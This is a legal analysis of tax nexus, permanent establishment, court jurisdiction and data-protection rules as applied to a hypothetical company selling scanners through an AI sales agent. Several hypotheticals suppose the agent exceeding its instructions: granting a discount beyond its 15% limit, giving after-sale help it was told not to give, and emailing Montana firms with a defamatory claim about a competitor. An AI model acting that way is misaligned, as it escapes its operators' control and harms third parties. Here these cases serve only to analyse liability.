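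*Taxation of Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a separate tax on autonomous AI, at a rate that depends on how much harm it does. It argues that one advantage of a new tax is that it would not be subject to the limits in existing international tax rules. Those limits suit businesses with premises, but not a taxpayer whose only physical location is on servers that could be anywhere. No such tax is needed for the scanner company, because it has staff in Ohio and already pays tax there.

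### Profit without people

If the server is a permanent establishment, Germany still has to determine how much profit belongs to it. The OECD's method is to treat the establishment as an independent business and work out what it would have earned.

Austry, Vann and colleagues set out the method in two steps in *The Relationship of Head Office and Its Foreign Permanent Establishments*. The tax authority first examines what the establishment does, which assets it uses and which risks it bears. It assigns assets and risks according to where people perform the "significant people functions", broadly the work of deciding to take them on and managing them. If a bank's staff in London decide to make a loan, for example, the loan and the interest on it belong to the London branch. The authority then prices the dealings between the establishment and the rest of the company as if the two were independent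 companies.

Nobody works at the Frankfurt server, so there are no significant people functions there. The stock of scanners, the brand and the risk of unpaid bills are all attributed to Ohio. The server is credited with roughly what an unrelated company would charge for hosting, which is its costs plus a small mark-up. Plowgian and colleagues find that cost-based returns are common for companies that run data centres for their own corporate group. They add that even if the group's main company had a permanent establishment in such a data centre, the extra profit would often be "minimal or zero".

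Countries do not apply the method uniformly. Austry and colleagues compared 13 countries, nearly all of them OECD members, and concluded that the OECD had not achieved the consensus it wanted. The US–Germany treaty keeps the older wording of the article on business profits, but its 2006 protocol applies by analogy the OECD's transfer pricing guidelines, which cover pricing between companies in the same group.

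According to Blumers and Kahle (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Unstaffed PEs*, German rules attribute the profit of an unstaffed establishment to the country where the staff in charge of it reside, so the country where the establishment stands does not tax it. They object that other OECD countries tax unstaffed establishments where they stand, so the German view leads to either double taxation or no taxation.

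Two countries could tax the same profit if a German company ran a server abroad from an office in Munich. Germany would tax it because the staff are in Munich, and the other country because the server is there. If a foreign company ran a server in Frankfurt from its home country, Germany would not tax the profit, and nobody would if the home country exempted the profits of foreign establishments. The Ohio company could not escape tax this way, because the United States taxes its companies' foreign branches and gives credit for foreign tax.

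Blumers and Kahle have the better reading of the treaty. The treaty's test is what a separate business would have earned, and an independent owner of a server would have earned something.

In two decisions in May 2023, the Düsseldorf Tax Court ruled that an unstaffed establishment can earn a large profit. PwC's *Profit allocation of cross-border pipeline operations* describes the decisions, which concerned a company headquartered in Germany with a pipeline network in Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands. The tax office wanted to give the Belgian and Dutch sections only what they would have earned from leasing out the pipe. The court held that independent operators of those sections would have kept the revenue from transport through them, and it accepted a division of profit based on turnover. PwC concludes that a lack of staff does not by itself justify cutting an establishment's profit to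 a negligible margin. The tax office appealed to the Federal Tax Court, so the decisions were not final when PwC wrote.

The pipeline is a weak precedent for the scanner company. Each section of pipe does work that customers pay for, and the pipeline company can measure how much oil passes through it. The Frankfurt server handles chats with both Californian and German buyers. Dividing profit by the turnover that passes through the server would therefore give Germany a share of the profit on sales to California, although neither the buyers nor the seller is in Germany.

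### Who made the decision?

The people test has its own difficulty when software makes the decisions. Collier and van Elzelingen (2026) point out in *AI and the Reliance on Decision-Making Tests in the Income Allocation Rules* that the rules for dividing a multinational's income give great weight to where someone takes certain decisions. The rules do not expressly require a human decision-maker, but they assume there is an identifiable one whose activities have a location. The use of AI shows how much the rules depend on that assumption.

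If a salesperson in Munich had agreed to sell 200 scanners at 40% off, the decision would clearly have been made in Germany. When the AI agent agrees to the sale, the decision could be attributed to the server in Frankfurt, the staff in Ohio who wrote the instructions, or perhaps the developer's engineers. Ohio is the best answer for ordinary sales, because staff there chose the software, set the 15% limit and can switch the agent off. Ohio fits the 40% discount less well, because nobody there decided to take that risk.

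Still, someone in Ohio decided to let software bargain without review, and that was a decision about risk made in a known place. The difficulty becomes serious only when software also makes such decisions, as it might in a company with no staff.

### What the establishment is worth

Suppose the company owns the Frankfurt server, and Germany determines that it is a permanent establishment. The following figures are illustrative. The company makes a 10% profit on its $3 million of German sales, or $300,000. The server costs $20,000 a year to run, and German taxes on profit total about 30%.

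| How Germany treats the server | Calculation | Profit taxed in Germany | German tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a hosting business | 10% of the $20,000 running costs | $2,000 | $600 |
| As a sales agent | $20 commission on each of 6,000 scanners, less running costs | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| As the seller | $300,000, less 20% for the work done in Ohio | $240,000 | $72,000 |

The $600 is the most likely result under the OECD's method, and it is probably less than an accountant would charge to prepare the return. To reach the $72,000, Germany would have to treat the server as if it bore the business's risks, which is hard to justify when nobody there manages them.

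The case for attributing the $30,000 to the machine seems stronger, because the AI agent does work for which a human sales agent would charge a commission. But an independent business that owned only the machine would not own the AI agent, so it would have to pay the Ohio company for the use of the software, its instructions and the customer data. That payment could absorb most of the commission.

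The United States would normally credit the German tax, up to the American tax on the same profit, so much of the dispute is about which government collects the money. But the German rate is nine percentage points higher than the US federal rate of 21%, so even with the maximum credit, the company would pay about $21,600 more tax in the last row of the table.

The profit Germany could tax would change if the company hired the employee in Leipzig to check orders. The employee would decide in Germany whether to accept a price, and the OECD's method assigns risk and profit to that kind of work. If the employee handled only the 40 orders a year with discounts above 15%, Germany's claim would cover the company's least profitable sales, some of which might make a loss. If the employee approved all 300 orders, an inspector could argue that the pricing risk on every German sale belonged to Germany.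 The company would answer that the employee merely applied limits set in Ohio, and it would need records of the approvals to prove it.

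## US state taxes and the test of nexus

The scanner company sells $600,000 of scanners a year in California, where it has no staff either. No tax treaty applies, because both the company and the state are American. California's power to tax the company depends on nexus, the connection a business must have with a state before that state may tax it or make it collect tax.

The US Constitution sets the minimum connection a state must have with a business to tax it. The Due Process Clause requires a definite link between the state and the taxpayer, as Leddy explains in *Experts Discuss Evolving Nexus Standard for State Tax Jurisdiction*. The Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states, requires a "substantial nexus", and tax lawyers generally think this is harder for a state to show.

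A company can have nexus with a state for sales tax but not for income tax, or the reverse. The customer pays sales tax, which the seller adds to the price and passes on to the state. If an out-of-state seller does not collect it, the customer owes the same amount as "use tax", but few customers pay it. The seller pays income tax on its own profit, and each state where it has nexus taxes a share of that profit.

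### Wayfair and the sales threshold

From 1967 to 2018, a state could make a business collect sales tax only if the business had a physical presence there, such as an employee or a warehouse. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that rule in *South Dakota v. Wayfair, Inc.* (2018). South Dakota, which has no income tax and relies heavily on sales tax, had passed a law in 2016 that openly defied the rule, hoping the Court would reconsider it. The law required a seller to collect the tax if, in a year, it delivered more than $100,000 of goods or services into the state or made at least 200 separate sales there. The online retailers Wayfair, Overstock and Newegg had no staff or property in South Dakota and did not collect the tax, so the state sued them.

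Five of the nine justices sided with South Dakota. Justice Anthony Kennedy compared a company that has one salesperson in every state with a company that has 500 salespeople in one place and a website. Under the old rule, the first company had to collect tax everywhere, while the second could make the same sales and collect almost none. The scanner company is a more extreme example of the second, because one AI agent does the work of the 500 salespeople. Kennedy reasoned that a seller could not do $100,000 of business in a state without taking advantage of the privilege of trading there, and that this was enough to establish nexus. Chief Justice John Roberts, in dissent, agreed that the Court had been wrong in 1967 but thought that only Congress should change a rule under which so much online trade had developed.

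The legal status of an AI agent does not matter under a sales threshold. The state only adds up deliveries, and each delivery counts the same whether the buyer ordered from a salesperson, a price list or an AI agent. In agency law and under tax treaties, by contrast, the result can depend on whether a person made the sale and where that person was.

The software can still affect the total, because an AI agent will take every order for a $20 charging cable, including those a salesperson might not bother with. In a state with a 200-sale test, 200 such orders would oblige the company to register and file returns for $4,000 of sales. These tests are becoming rarer. South Dakota dropped its test in 2023, and Illinois dropped its test from January 2026, according to Leddy.

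*Wayfair* did not settle how low a state may set its threshold. The majority noted that South Dakota spared small sellers, did not apply its law to past sales and belonged to an agreement of more than 20 states to simplify their sales taxes. A state whose tax system lacked these features might still lose a case brought by a small business.

### The company's duty in California

California has no transaction count, and *AB 147* (2019) set its dollar threshold at $500,000, five times South Dakota's. Under *Use Tax Collection Requirements Based on Sales into California*, the current guide from the state's sales tax agency (CDTFA), a remote seller must register and collect tax if its deliveries of goods into the state exceeded that figure in the current or previous calendar year. Sales by related companies count toward the threshold.

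The scanner company's $600,000 in sales puts it over the threshold. At the state's basic rate of 7.25%, it must collect about $43,500 a year from its customers, plus local district taxes, except on sales to buyers who will resell the scanners. If it fails to collect the tax, California can demand the money from the company, which would take nearly three-quarters of the $60,000 it would earn at the 10% profit margin assumed for Germany.

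Because only the dollar value of sales counts, selling at too low a price can keep a company below the threshold. Suppose its other Californian sales had come to $430,000. Selling the 200 scanners at $300 each would bring the total to $490,000, and the company would have no duty to collect tax. At $425 each, the lowest price its instructions allow, the total would be $515,000 and the company would have to collect.

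The AI agent can also get the tax wrong. If it tells the buyer of the 200 scanners that the $60,000 price includes tax, the company still owes California about $4,000 of that sum.

### Representatives in a state

A company below the threshold can still have nexus through physical presence. CDTFA lists stock or an office in California, equipment leased there (including a computer server), and representatives there who take orders or make sales. A business with $50,000 of sales in California that leased a whole server in Los Angeles to run its AI agent would have to collect tax. It is less clear whether renting ordinary cloud capacity creates nexus, since the customer leases no particular machine.

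The rule on representatives goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Scripto, Inc. v. Carson* (1960). Scripto, an Atlanta company, sold pens printed with advertising. It had no office or stock for this business in Florida, but ten brokers who lived there showed samples to customers and sent the orders to Atlanta, where the company accepted or refused them. Florida billed Scripto for $5,150.66 of uncollected tax, which at a 3% rate meant sales of about $170,000 over four years. Scripto argued that the brokers were independent contractors who also worked for others. The Court thought this made no constitutional difference, and feared that ruling otherwise would open the way to "a stampede of tax avoidance".

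In *Tyler Pipe Industries, Inc. v. Washington State* (1987), the Court went further and let Washington tax Tyler's wholesale sales, even though the company had no property or employees in the state and sold there through one independent contractor. Tax treaties, by contrast, exempt independent agents.

The scanner company's AI agent does much of what Scripto's brokers did. It finds out what a customer needs, persuades the customer to buy and produces an order. The justices in *Scripto* considered the "nature and extent" of the company's activities in Florida rather than relying on contractual labels. A tax official could argue that calling the agent "software" should matter no more than calling a broker an "independent contractor".

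The comparison fails because the brokers lived in Florida and solicited customers there, whereas the AI agent runs in Frankfurt on instructions from Ohio. In 1967, seven years after *Scripto*, the Court held that a mail-order firm that reached its customers only by mail and common carrier had no nexus, so it did not treat soliciting from a distance as equivalent to having a representative in the state. *Wayfair* overruled the 1967 case, but it relied on the retailers' sales and online contacts and did not treat a website as anyone's representative.

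Massachusetts argued that online sellers had physical property in the state because their websites left cookies, which are small files, on visitors' computers. Leddy reports that the state's highest court rejected this argument in 2022. A chat with an AI agent leaves even less than a cookie on a visitor's computer.

There is also no person whom a state could treat as the company's representative. If the AI agent is a tool, the company itself is dealing with Californians remotely, as a firm does when its staff in Ohio answer the telephone. A state legislature could define "representative" to include software, but it would gain little, because any seller with substantial sales already exceeds the threshold.

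People who refer customers to an AI agent can create nexus for the seller. *From Cookies to Clicks* (EisnerAmper, 2026) describes a 2008 New York law under which the state presumes that a seller has nexus if it pays New York residents for referrals, including website links, that bring in more than $10,000 of sales in the state over four quarters. If a consultant in Buffalo earned a commission by linking to the scanner company's chat, 21 scanners sold in the state at list price would be enough. If the company let its AI agent sign up such partners, it could acquire nexus in New York before any of its staff in Ohio knew about them.

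### Public Law 86-272

States that tax profit also have thresholds. The Multistate Tax Commission, a body through which states coordinate their taxes, recommends $500,000 of sales, adjusted for inflation since 2003. California's threshold follows the same design and had passed $700,000 by 2024, so the scanner company is probably below it for now. If the AI agent doubled the company's Californian sales to $1.2 million, they would exceed the threshold. At a 10% margin, the company would earn $120,000 on those sales and owe about $10,600 a year at California's 8.84% corporate rate.

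A federal statute may still prevent California from charging it. Congress passed Public Law 86-272 in 1959, out of concern that small firms would face income tax in every state where they took orders. The law bars a state from taxing a company's net income from interstate commerce if the company's only business there is to solicit orders for tangible goods, and it sends those orders outside the state for approval or rejection and fills them from outside the state. Exceeding a state's sales threshold does not remove the protection.

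Public Law 86-272 protects sellers only from taxes on net income, not from sales tax or a tax on gross receipts like the one Tyler Pipe paid. It also covers only trade between states. In the Multistate Tax Commission's view, the statute does not cover foreign commerce, so a German company that sold scanners to Californians would be protected only if California chose to extend the rule.

The goods must be tangible. Scanners qualify, but services, software licences and rentals do not. An AI agent that offers every buyer a $40 extended warranty puts the protection at risk, because a warranty plan is a service.

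The activity must be solicitation, which covers asking for orders and work that is "entirely ancillary" to asking for them. That phrase comes from the Supreme Court's 1992 decision about the chewing-gum maker Wrigley, whose sales staff in Wisconsin replaced stale gum in shops. The Court held that replacing the gum was not ancillary, because Wrigley had a reason to keep its gum fresh whether or not its staff were seeking orders. Trivial amounts of other activity do not count against a company.

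Approval and shipment must both happen outside the state. The scanner company meets the shipment condition because it ships from Ohio. It would fail that condition if it kept stock in a California warehouse, even one that belonged to an online marketplace.

### Help by chat after the sale

The Multistate Tax Commission publishes a statement of how states should apply Public Law 86-272. In August 2021 it adopted a new version as a recommendation to the states, according to its *P.L. 86-272 Statement of Information Project*. The new version has eleven examples about online sellers, and in eight of them the seller loses the law's protection.

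When a company regularly advises customers by chat or e-mail on how to use its products after delivery, the Multistate Tax Commission considers this a business activity in the customer's state that goes beyond solicitation. A company that only posts a fixed list of questions and answers keeps its protection from that state's income tax, because static text on a website does not count as activity there. So a scanner company can post a page on how to pair a scanner with a tablet without losing its protection, but it may become taxable if its AI agent gives customers the same explanation in a chat.

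The second of the two steps in the Commission's argument, that after-sale help is not solicitation, is sound. Whether or not they hope for another order, companies help customers with faulty scanners to protect their reputation and avoid returns, just as Wrigley replaced stale gum.

The first step, that the chat happens in the customer's state, is much easier to dispute. Public Law 86-272 concerns business activities "within such State", and people in 1959 would not ordinarily have thought that a company in Ohio was doing business in California when it answered a letter from Los Angeles. The Commission relies on the remark in *Wayfair* that a business may be present in a state "in a meaningful way" without being there physically. But the Court was interpreting the Constitution, which judges can reinterpret as trade changes, whereas only Congress can amend a statute. *P.L. 86-272*, a commentary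 by the law firm Blank Rome, criticises the Commission for severely narrowing the statute's protection.

### The court cases in California and New York

Deloitte's *The MTC and P.L. 86-272 Protections in the Internet Age* (2022) describes how California and New York took up the Commission's position. New Jersey published similar guidance in 2023. The American Catalog Mailers Association, which represents merchants who sell by catalogue, telephone and internet, sued California and New York.

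California's Franchise Tax Board issued its version in 2022 as guidance to its staff and taxpayers. In December 2023 a San Francisco court declared that guidance void because the board had skipped the public procedure that state law requires for regulations. The court did not decide whether the guidance conflicted with Public Law 86-272, so the board can probably still argue for the same reading when it audits a particular company.

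New York had followed the required procedure and issued a regulation in December 2023. The American Catalog Mailers Association argued that the regulation conflicted with the federal statute, and lost at trial in April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *New York Ruling on Out-of-State Online Retailers Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the trial judge had let a state tax companies for activities "conducted remotely online". In *American Catalog Mailers Association v. Department of Taxation and Finance* (2026), five judges of the New York Appellate Division unanimously upheld the regulation on 7 May 2026.

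The association mainly argued that the regulation taxed online activity wherever it took place. The judges replied that the regulation, read as a whole, covers only activity in New York. They conceded that a company unable to separate its New York chats from the rest might end up paying tax because of its online business in general, but thought a court could examine this only on the facts of a real case.

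The association also argued that online activity conducted from outside a state could never be activity "within" it, as Congress understood the word in 1959. The judges answered that the statute depends on the nature of an activity, not the means of carrying it out. They quoted a congressman who spoke in 1959 of firms that solicited orders "just through the mail". The quotation shows that Congress meant to protect sellers who never visited a state, but it does not show that Congress thought a letter from Ohio was an activity in New York. Based on the statute's wording, the association has the stronger argument on this point.

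Its last argument, that the regulation destroyed the clear rule Congress wanted, was weak, because detailed examples tell sellers more than the statute does.

The association had challenged only the text of the regulation, so the judges did not decide whether New York correctly identifies the activities that make a seller taxable. A seller with a tax bill can still ask a court to decide that. New York cannot apply the rule to years before December 2023, according to BDO's *New York's Revised P.L. 86-272 Regulation Survives Judicial Appeal*.

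### An AI agent that takes orders and gives help

Most of the scanner company's exposure to income tax comes from the variety of things its AI agent does. Under the Commission's reading, only some of these activities expose the company to the tax.

| What the AI agent does for a Californian customer | Protected? |
|---|---|
| Describes the scanners and bargains over price | Yes |
| Accepts an order | Probably |
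| Says when a parcel will arrive | Yes |
| Explains how to use a delivered scanner | No |
| Passes a complaint to staff in Ohio | Yes |
| Settles the complaint itself with a refund | No |
| Sends a software update that repairs a scanner | No |
| Chases an unpaid invoice | No |
| Stores customers' questions for use in designing new products | Probably not |

The last row is an inference from the Commission's example of cookies that gather customers' searches to help a seller plan new products. Chat logs contain much more than search terms, and a company that keeps them will be tempted to use them the same way.

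An order that the AI agent accepts is the hardest case. Public Law 86-272 does not require a human to approve an order. If a buyer types an order in Los Angeles and software accepts it in Frankfurt, the order has left California, so the company meets the literal condition. If the cloud provider ran the software in a Californian data centre, the order would not leave the state, and the company could lose its protection because of a choice about computing costs.

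California could argue that the server's location does not matter. The Multistate Tax Commission treats a conversation through a website as activity in the customer's state, and lists "approving or accepting orders" among the activities that lose protection there. If the bargaining happens in California, the AI agent's final "agreed" arguably does too. But the Commission also treats an ordinary web shop, where customers choose goods and pay without staff involvement, as protected, and it assumes that the shop approves the orders elsewhere. The scanner company could fairly claim the same treatment, especially if a separate ordering system in Ohio checked each order before confirming it.

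An independent contractor who sells for several companies, such as a human broker, can make sales in a state and even keep an office there without those companies losing the protection of Public Law 86-272. The AI agent cannot use this exception because it works for one seller and is not a contractor.

For the scanner company, the after-sale help matters more than the orders because the help alone removes the company's protection in a state that follows the Commission. The company loses that protection for the whole tax year, even if it offered the help for only a month. A single stray answer would probably be trivial, but an answer that the company deployed the software to give would not be, because the Commission does not normally regard an activity as trivial if it is regular or follows company policy.

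An AI agent that is instructed to handle only sales but helps with broken scanners anyway, as helpful models tend to do, falls between the two cases. The company never adopted a policy of helping, but its logs might contain 300 such conversations in a year, which it would struggle to call trivial. Removing the feature therefore preserves the tax protection only if the agent follows its instructions.

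### Who collects the tax when a shopping agent buys

So far the AI agent has belonged to the seller. But if a California warehouse asks a shopping agent run by a separate company to buy ten scanners, that company may be the one that has to collect sales tax on the order.

Every state with a sales tax has a marketplace facilitator law. States passed these laws because collecting tax from Amazon and similar sites was easier than collecting it from the thousands of small sellers who traded through them. In California, under CDTFA's *Tax Guide for Marketplace Facilitator Act*, the site's operator has counted as the retailer since October 2019 if it meets three conditions. It must have a contract with the sellers to facilitate their sales for payment. It must connect buyer and seller, for example by passing on offers or running the technology that brings them together. It must also do at least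 one more task for the seller's products, such as listing them, taking orders, processing payments or handling returns.

An operator easily meets these conditions if it shows the scanners in its own app, takes the warehouse's payment and sends the order to the scanner company under a contract, so the operator collects the tax. Aleksandra Bal reaches the same conclusion about integrated checkouts in the Bloomberg Government article, and regards control of the payment as the main trigger. If the app instead sends the buyer to the merchant's own checkout, Bal thinks the merchant will probably remain the seller.

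California also treats an operator as a facilitator only if it has a contract with the seller. A shopping agent can complete the checkout on the scanner company's website with the warehouse's card, but its operator has no contract with the scanner company. The operator is therefore not a facilitator, and the scanner company must collect the tax as it would if a person had placed the order.

An operator that qualifies as a marketplace facilitator must collect the tax only if it has its own nexus with California, through physical presence or more than $500,000 of deliveries into the state, including the sales it facilitates. If a start-up has no presence in California and its app has arranged only $80,000 of sales there, the duty stays with the scanner company, which may have assumed that the app was collecting the tax. CDTFA advises sellers to keep an agreement or other record showing that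 the facilitator is registered.

Sales through a facilitator still count towards the seller's own threshold. If the scanner company sold $450,000 through its website and $150,000 through a registered operator's app, it would have $600,000 of Californian sales and would have to register. It would collect tax on the $450,000, and the operator would collect tax on the rest. If it sold everything through the app, it would not need to register.

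The operator becomes the retailer only for tax purposes. If the ten scanners are faulty, the warehouse's contract is still with the company named as the seller in the terms of sale, normally the scanner company, even though the operator files the tax return.

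## Where a business can be sued or regulated because of its agent

The Californian buyer who wants 200 scanners at $300 each would rather sue in California than in Ohio. A Californian court can hear the claim only if it has personal jurisdiction, which is power over a particular defendant. The Due Process Clause limits this power, as it limits nexus in state taxation, but no dollar threshold determines whether a court has it. The court looks at what the company did in or toward the state and how that relates to the lawsuit.

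### General and specific jurisdiction

A court with general jurisdiction over a company can hear any claim against it, wherever the events took place. American courts once claimed this power wherever a company did a lot of business. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Personal Jurisdiction*, the Supreme Court sharply limited it in *Daimler* (2014). A company is now normally subject to general jurisdiction only where it is incorporated and where it is headquartered, which for the scanner company means Ohio.

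A court has specific jurisdiction only if the defendant purposely made contact with the state, the claim arises out of or relates to that contact, and hearing the case there is reasonable.

A representative's contacts with a state can count as the principal's. In *International Shoe* (1945), a Missouri shoe company had about a dozen salespeople in Washington State, who showed samples and sent orders back to St. Louis. The company had no office in Washington, but the Supreme Court let the state sue it there for unpaid contributions to the unemployment fund. A company can act only through others, so the regular work of its salespeople counted as its own activity in the state.

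### Briskin v. Shopify

The Ninth Circuit's *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025) concerned a company that reached a state's residents only through software. In June 2019 Brandon Briskin, a Californian, used his iPhone to buy athletic wear from a brand's website. Shopify, a Canadian company that runs online shops for merchants, supplied the payment form, which did not mention Shopify. Briskin alleged that Shopify also put tracking cookies on his phone, built a profile of him and sold it to merchants.

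The trial judge and a three-judge appeal panel found no jurisdiction in California. Shopify argued that it operated nationwide regardless of where shoppers were, and that only 8% of its merchants were in California. Ninth Circuit precedent supported Shopify because it required "differential targeting", meaning that the defendant had singled out the state.

A panel of eleven judges then reheard the case, and in April 2025 ten of them ruled for Briskin. The majority overruled the targeting requirement because it let a company aim at all 50 states and escape suit in nearly all of them. An interactive platform now counts as aiming its conduct at a state if its contacts there are its "own choice" and not "random, isolated, or fortuitous". Shopify had conceded that its software could tell that Briskin's phone was in California when it installed the cookies. The judges also cited *Walden v. Fiore*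 (2014), in which the Supreme Court treated entry into a state "through an agent, goods, mail, or some other means" as a relevant contact. An AI agent fits "some other means" without having to be an agent in the legal sense.

Shopify's software put a cookie on Briskin's phone, as it did with every shopper, without anyone at Shopify deciding to do so. The court treated this as Shopify's choice because Shopify had built its business that way.

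In January 2026 the trial judge dismissed Briskin's claims on other grounds, with leave to try again, because Briskin had shown only what Shopify did in 2021, not in 2019. Goldman, in *The Ninth Circuit Wrecked Internet Jurisdiction Law…And For What?*, asks whether California still has jurisdiction if Shopify never broke California law. It should, because otherwise courts would have to try a case before deciding whether they could hear it.

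In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied *Briskin* to 3Commas, an Estonian company that provides software for cryptocurrency trading. DLA Piper's *Ninth Circuit Expands Personal Jurisdiction Over Foreign Tech Platforms* (2026) lists the company's contacts with California that persuaded two of the three judges that it could be sued there. The company collected customers' IP addresses and billing details, its privacy policy had a section on Californian rights, and its contract with a Californian supplier chose California's courts for disputes. The third judge objected that nothing showed the company knew these particular customers were Californians. The Ninth Circuit (2026) marked the decision "not for publication", so it does not bind later panels.

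Courts elsewhere have required more. In *Rosenthal v. Bloomingdale's, Inc.*, a Massachusetts shopper sued over software that recorded his visits to the retailer's website. The trial judge dismissed the case, finding that the recording took place outside Massachusetts and that Bloomingdale's had not initiated contact with the state. The First Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2024. Boyd's *Over-the-Air in Personam* notes that the Supreme Court has given no specific guidance on contacts made through modern technology.

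### An AI agent that picks its own market

Suppose the scanner company tells its AI agent to find new customers and lets it send e-mail. The agent finds warehouses opening near Billings, Montana, writes to 40 of them, and adds that a Billings competitor's scanners catch fire. The competitor sues for defamation in Montana before the company has ever received an order from there. Did the company direct its activity at Montana?

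The argument for yes is that the company told its software to find customers and set no geographic limit, so it chose every place the software might reasonably go. A company that paid a telephone sales firm to call any warehouse in the country could not dismiss the calls to Montana as the sales firm's idea. It also doesn't matter that Montana was a small part of the plan. In 1984 the Supreme Court let New Hampshire hear a libel suit against *Hustler* magazine, although the state accounted for less than 1% of its circulation. American law also generally holds whoever deployed the software responsible for what it does, as Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) concludes.

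The argument against jurisdiction is that the defendant must have chosen the contact with the state, not merely been able to foresee it. In *World-Wide Volkswagen* (1980), a family bought an Audi in New York and had a crash in Oklahoma. The Supreme Court held that Oklahoma courts could not hear their claim against the New York dealer, although any dealer knows that cars travel. Nobody at the scanner company picked Montana or knew about the e-mails, whereas Shopify's software at least did what its engineers had designed it to do. For wrongs such as defamation, courts also ask whether the defendant knew that the harm would occur in the state, and software has no knowledge in the legal sense.

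The argument for jurisdiction in Montana is stronger if the company set no limit on which states its agent could contact. The Audi reached Oklahoma because its owners drove it there, whereas the company's own software wrote to a business in Montana. Goldman also asks whether targeting every state differs from targeting none, and with AI agents it seems to. A company whose chat window waits for visitors targets no particular state, but a company that sends out an agent to find buyers targets each state where the agent contacts businesses.

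The argument against jurisdiction is stronger if the company had instructed the AI agent to operate only in Ohio and neighbouring states and the agent did not follow the instruction. Courts ordinarily do not count a salesperson's unauthorised trip as the employer's contact unless the employer accepts the benefit. Because an AI agent has no authority to exceed, a court would have to ask directly whether the company chose to send the e-mails. A limit that the company had tested and enforced would be good evidence that it did not.

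The question matters less once orders arrive, because the company then knowingly ships parcels to Billings. In a 2023 case that the *Briskin* majority relied on, a New York company sold health products through Amazon. The Ninth Circuit let the products' manufacturer sue the seller in Arizona because its sales there were part of its regular business and it had some control over where the goods went. A single online sale is usually not enough to allow such a suit.

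No court appears to have ruled on contacts that an AI agent chose for itself. Baker McKenzie finds few American decisions that refer to AI agents. In the nearest case, described in Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company Inc v Perplexity AI Inc* (2025), publishers sued Perplexity in New York, citing its hiring there, its advertising in Times Square and a web page inviting users to "Discover New York with Perplexity". The court let the case go ahead, but people at Perplexity had made all those choices.

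### The scanner company in a Californian court

The scanner company has no such argument in California. It ships about 1,200 scanners a year there as part of its regular business and chooses to fill each order. The buyer's claim to the 200 scanners arises directly out of those sales. Registering to collect Californian sales tax would be further evidence that the company knows where its customers are. A buyer in Nevada could not use the Californian sales to sue in California over scanners delivered to Nevada, because that claim has nothing to do with California.

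The result would be the same if the company sold from a price list. The AI agent matters more if it accepts the buyer's terms, because a company can agree in advance to be sued in a particular court. Suppose the buyer sends a purchase order requiring all disputes to be heard in a Los Angeles court, and the AI agent replies "agreed". American courts generally enforce such clauses between businesses, so the company could lose its objection to being sued there even if no one in Ohio had read the clause.

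### Branches and directed activities in EU law

The European Union's Brussels Ia Regulation determines which member state's courts hear a civil dispute. A claimant must generally sue where the defendant is based, but there are exceptions.

One exception covers disputes arising from the operations of a "branch, agency or other establishment". In *Somafer* (1978), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) described this as a place of business that appears permanent, has a management, and is equipped to negotiate with customers so that they need not deal with the parent company. An AI agent negotiates as a branch does, but it has no management and no place that customers could identify. In practice the test requires people, and the CJEU has not considered whether software could replace them.

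The other exception, for consumers, depends on the market a business serves. A consumer may sue at home if the trader "directs" its activities to the consumer's country "by any means". The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *Pammer v Reederei Karl Schlüter* (2010), which joined two cases under an earlier regulation with the same wording. Pammer, an Austrian, had booked a voyage on a German company's freighter and wanted the rest of his money back because he found that the ship did not match its online description. In the other case, a German guest left the Hotel Alpenhof in Austria without paying, and the hotel sued him in Austria.

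The judges held that, for a website to direct activities to a country, the trader must have shown before the contract that it intended to do business with consumers there. It is not enough on its own that people in that country can open the site. Evidence of intent includes paying a search engine to reach those consumers, listing telephone numbers with an international code, mentioning customers from several countries, and letting customers book in a language or currency not usual in the trader's own country.

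A company that puts a language model in its chat window may create this last kind of evidence by accident. The scanner company's website is in English, but if a visitor writes in German, the AI agent will probably answer in German, quote a price in euros if asked, and confirm the order. A court would have to decide whether this shows that the company intended to sell to customers in Germany or only that the software can handle such requests. *Pammer* is a useful guide because the freighter company in that case had sold through another firm's website. The CJEU told the Austrian court to ask whether the freighter company "was or should have been aware" of that firm's international business. By the same test, a seller with German orders in its books should be aware that its AI agent is selling to customers in Germany.

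### Establishment in data protection law

In data protection law, "establishment" has a much looser meaning. Weltimmo, a company registered in Slovakia, ran Hungarian-language websites that advertised property in Hungary for a fee. Hungary's data protection authority fined it for mishandling advertisers' personal data, and Weltimmo denied that Hungarian law applied. In *Weltimmo v NAIH* (2015), the CJEU agreed with the authority on the meaning of establishment. Woods (2015) explains that under this ruling any real and effective activity, "even a minimal one", is enough if the company exercises it through stable arrangements. Weltimmo had a representative and a bank account in Hungary. According to Covington's *Weltimmo CJEU rules on applicable law* (2015), one representative can be enough in some circumstances.

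The representative in *Weltimmo* was human, and no court has treated an AI agent as such a representative. Renting cloud servers in Frankfurt does not by itself give the scanner company an establishment in Germany, but its employee in Leipzig who checks orders probably does.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which in 2018 replaced the law applied in *Weltimmo*, also covers companies with no establishment in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor those people's behaviour. The scanner company can argue that it offers scanners to warehouses, not to people. That argument is weaker if its AI agent remembers each purchasing manager and uses past chats to predict how hard the manager will bargain, because such profiling looks like monitoring.

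### The Spanish guidance

In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, guidance that treats AI agents as "means" of processing personal data. The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A company that chooses to use an AI agent has decided how to process the data, so it remains responsible. Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog, summarises the position as treating AI agents "not as autonomous legal actors".

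The AEPD compares each arrangement with the same work done by people. If an AI agent replaces the employee who books business trips and consults the same services, the processing is the same. The comparison is harder when the agent adds something nobody asked for. The guidance lists "new purposes" among the possible effects of using AI agents, and warns that an agent might give consents or enter into contracts for its user. Yet a controller is by definition whoever determines the purposes of the processing. The AEPD deals with this by requiring the company to control what its agent may do, which is sensible but assumes the company is able to. A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026) notes that, according to the guidance, responsibilities are harder to determine when an agent acts autonomously.

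The guidance is one national authority's view and does not bind the courts or the German authorities. It also addresses who is responsible, but not which country's law applies.

### The scanner company in Germany

| Test | Does it require people in the country? | The scanner company in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Branch, agency or other establishment | In practice, yes | Not met |
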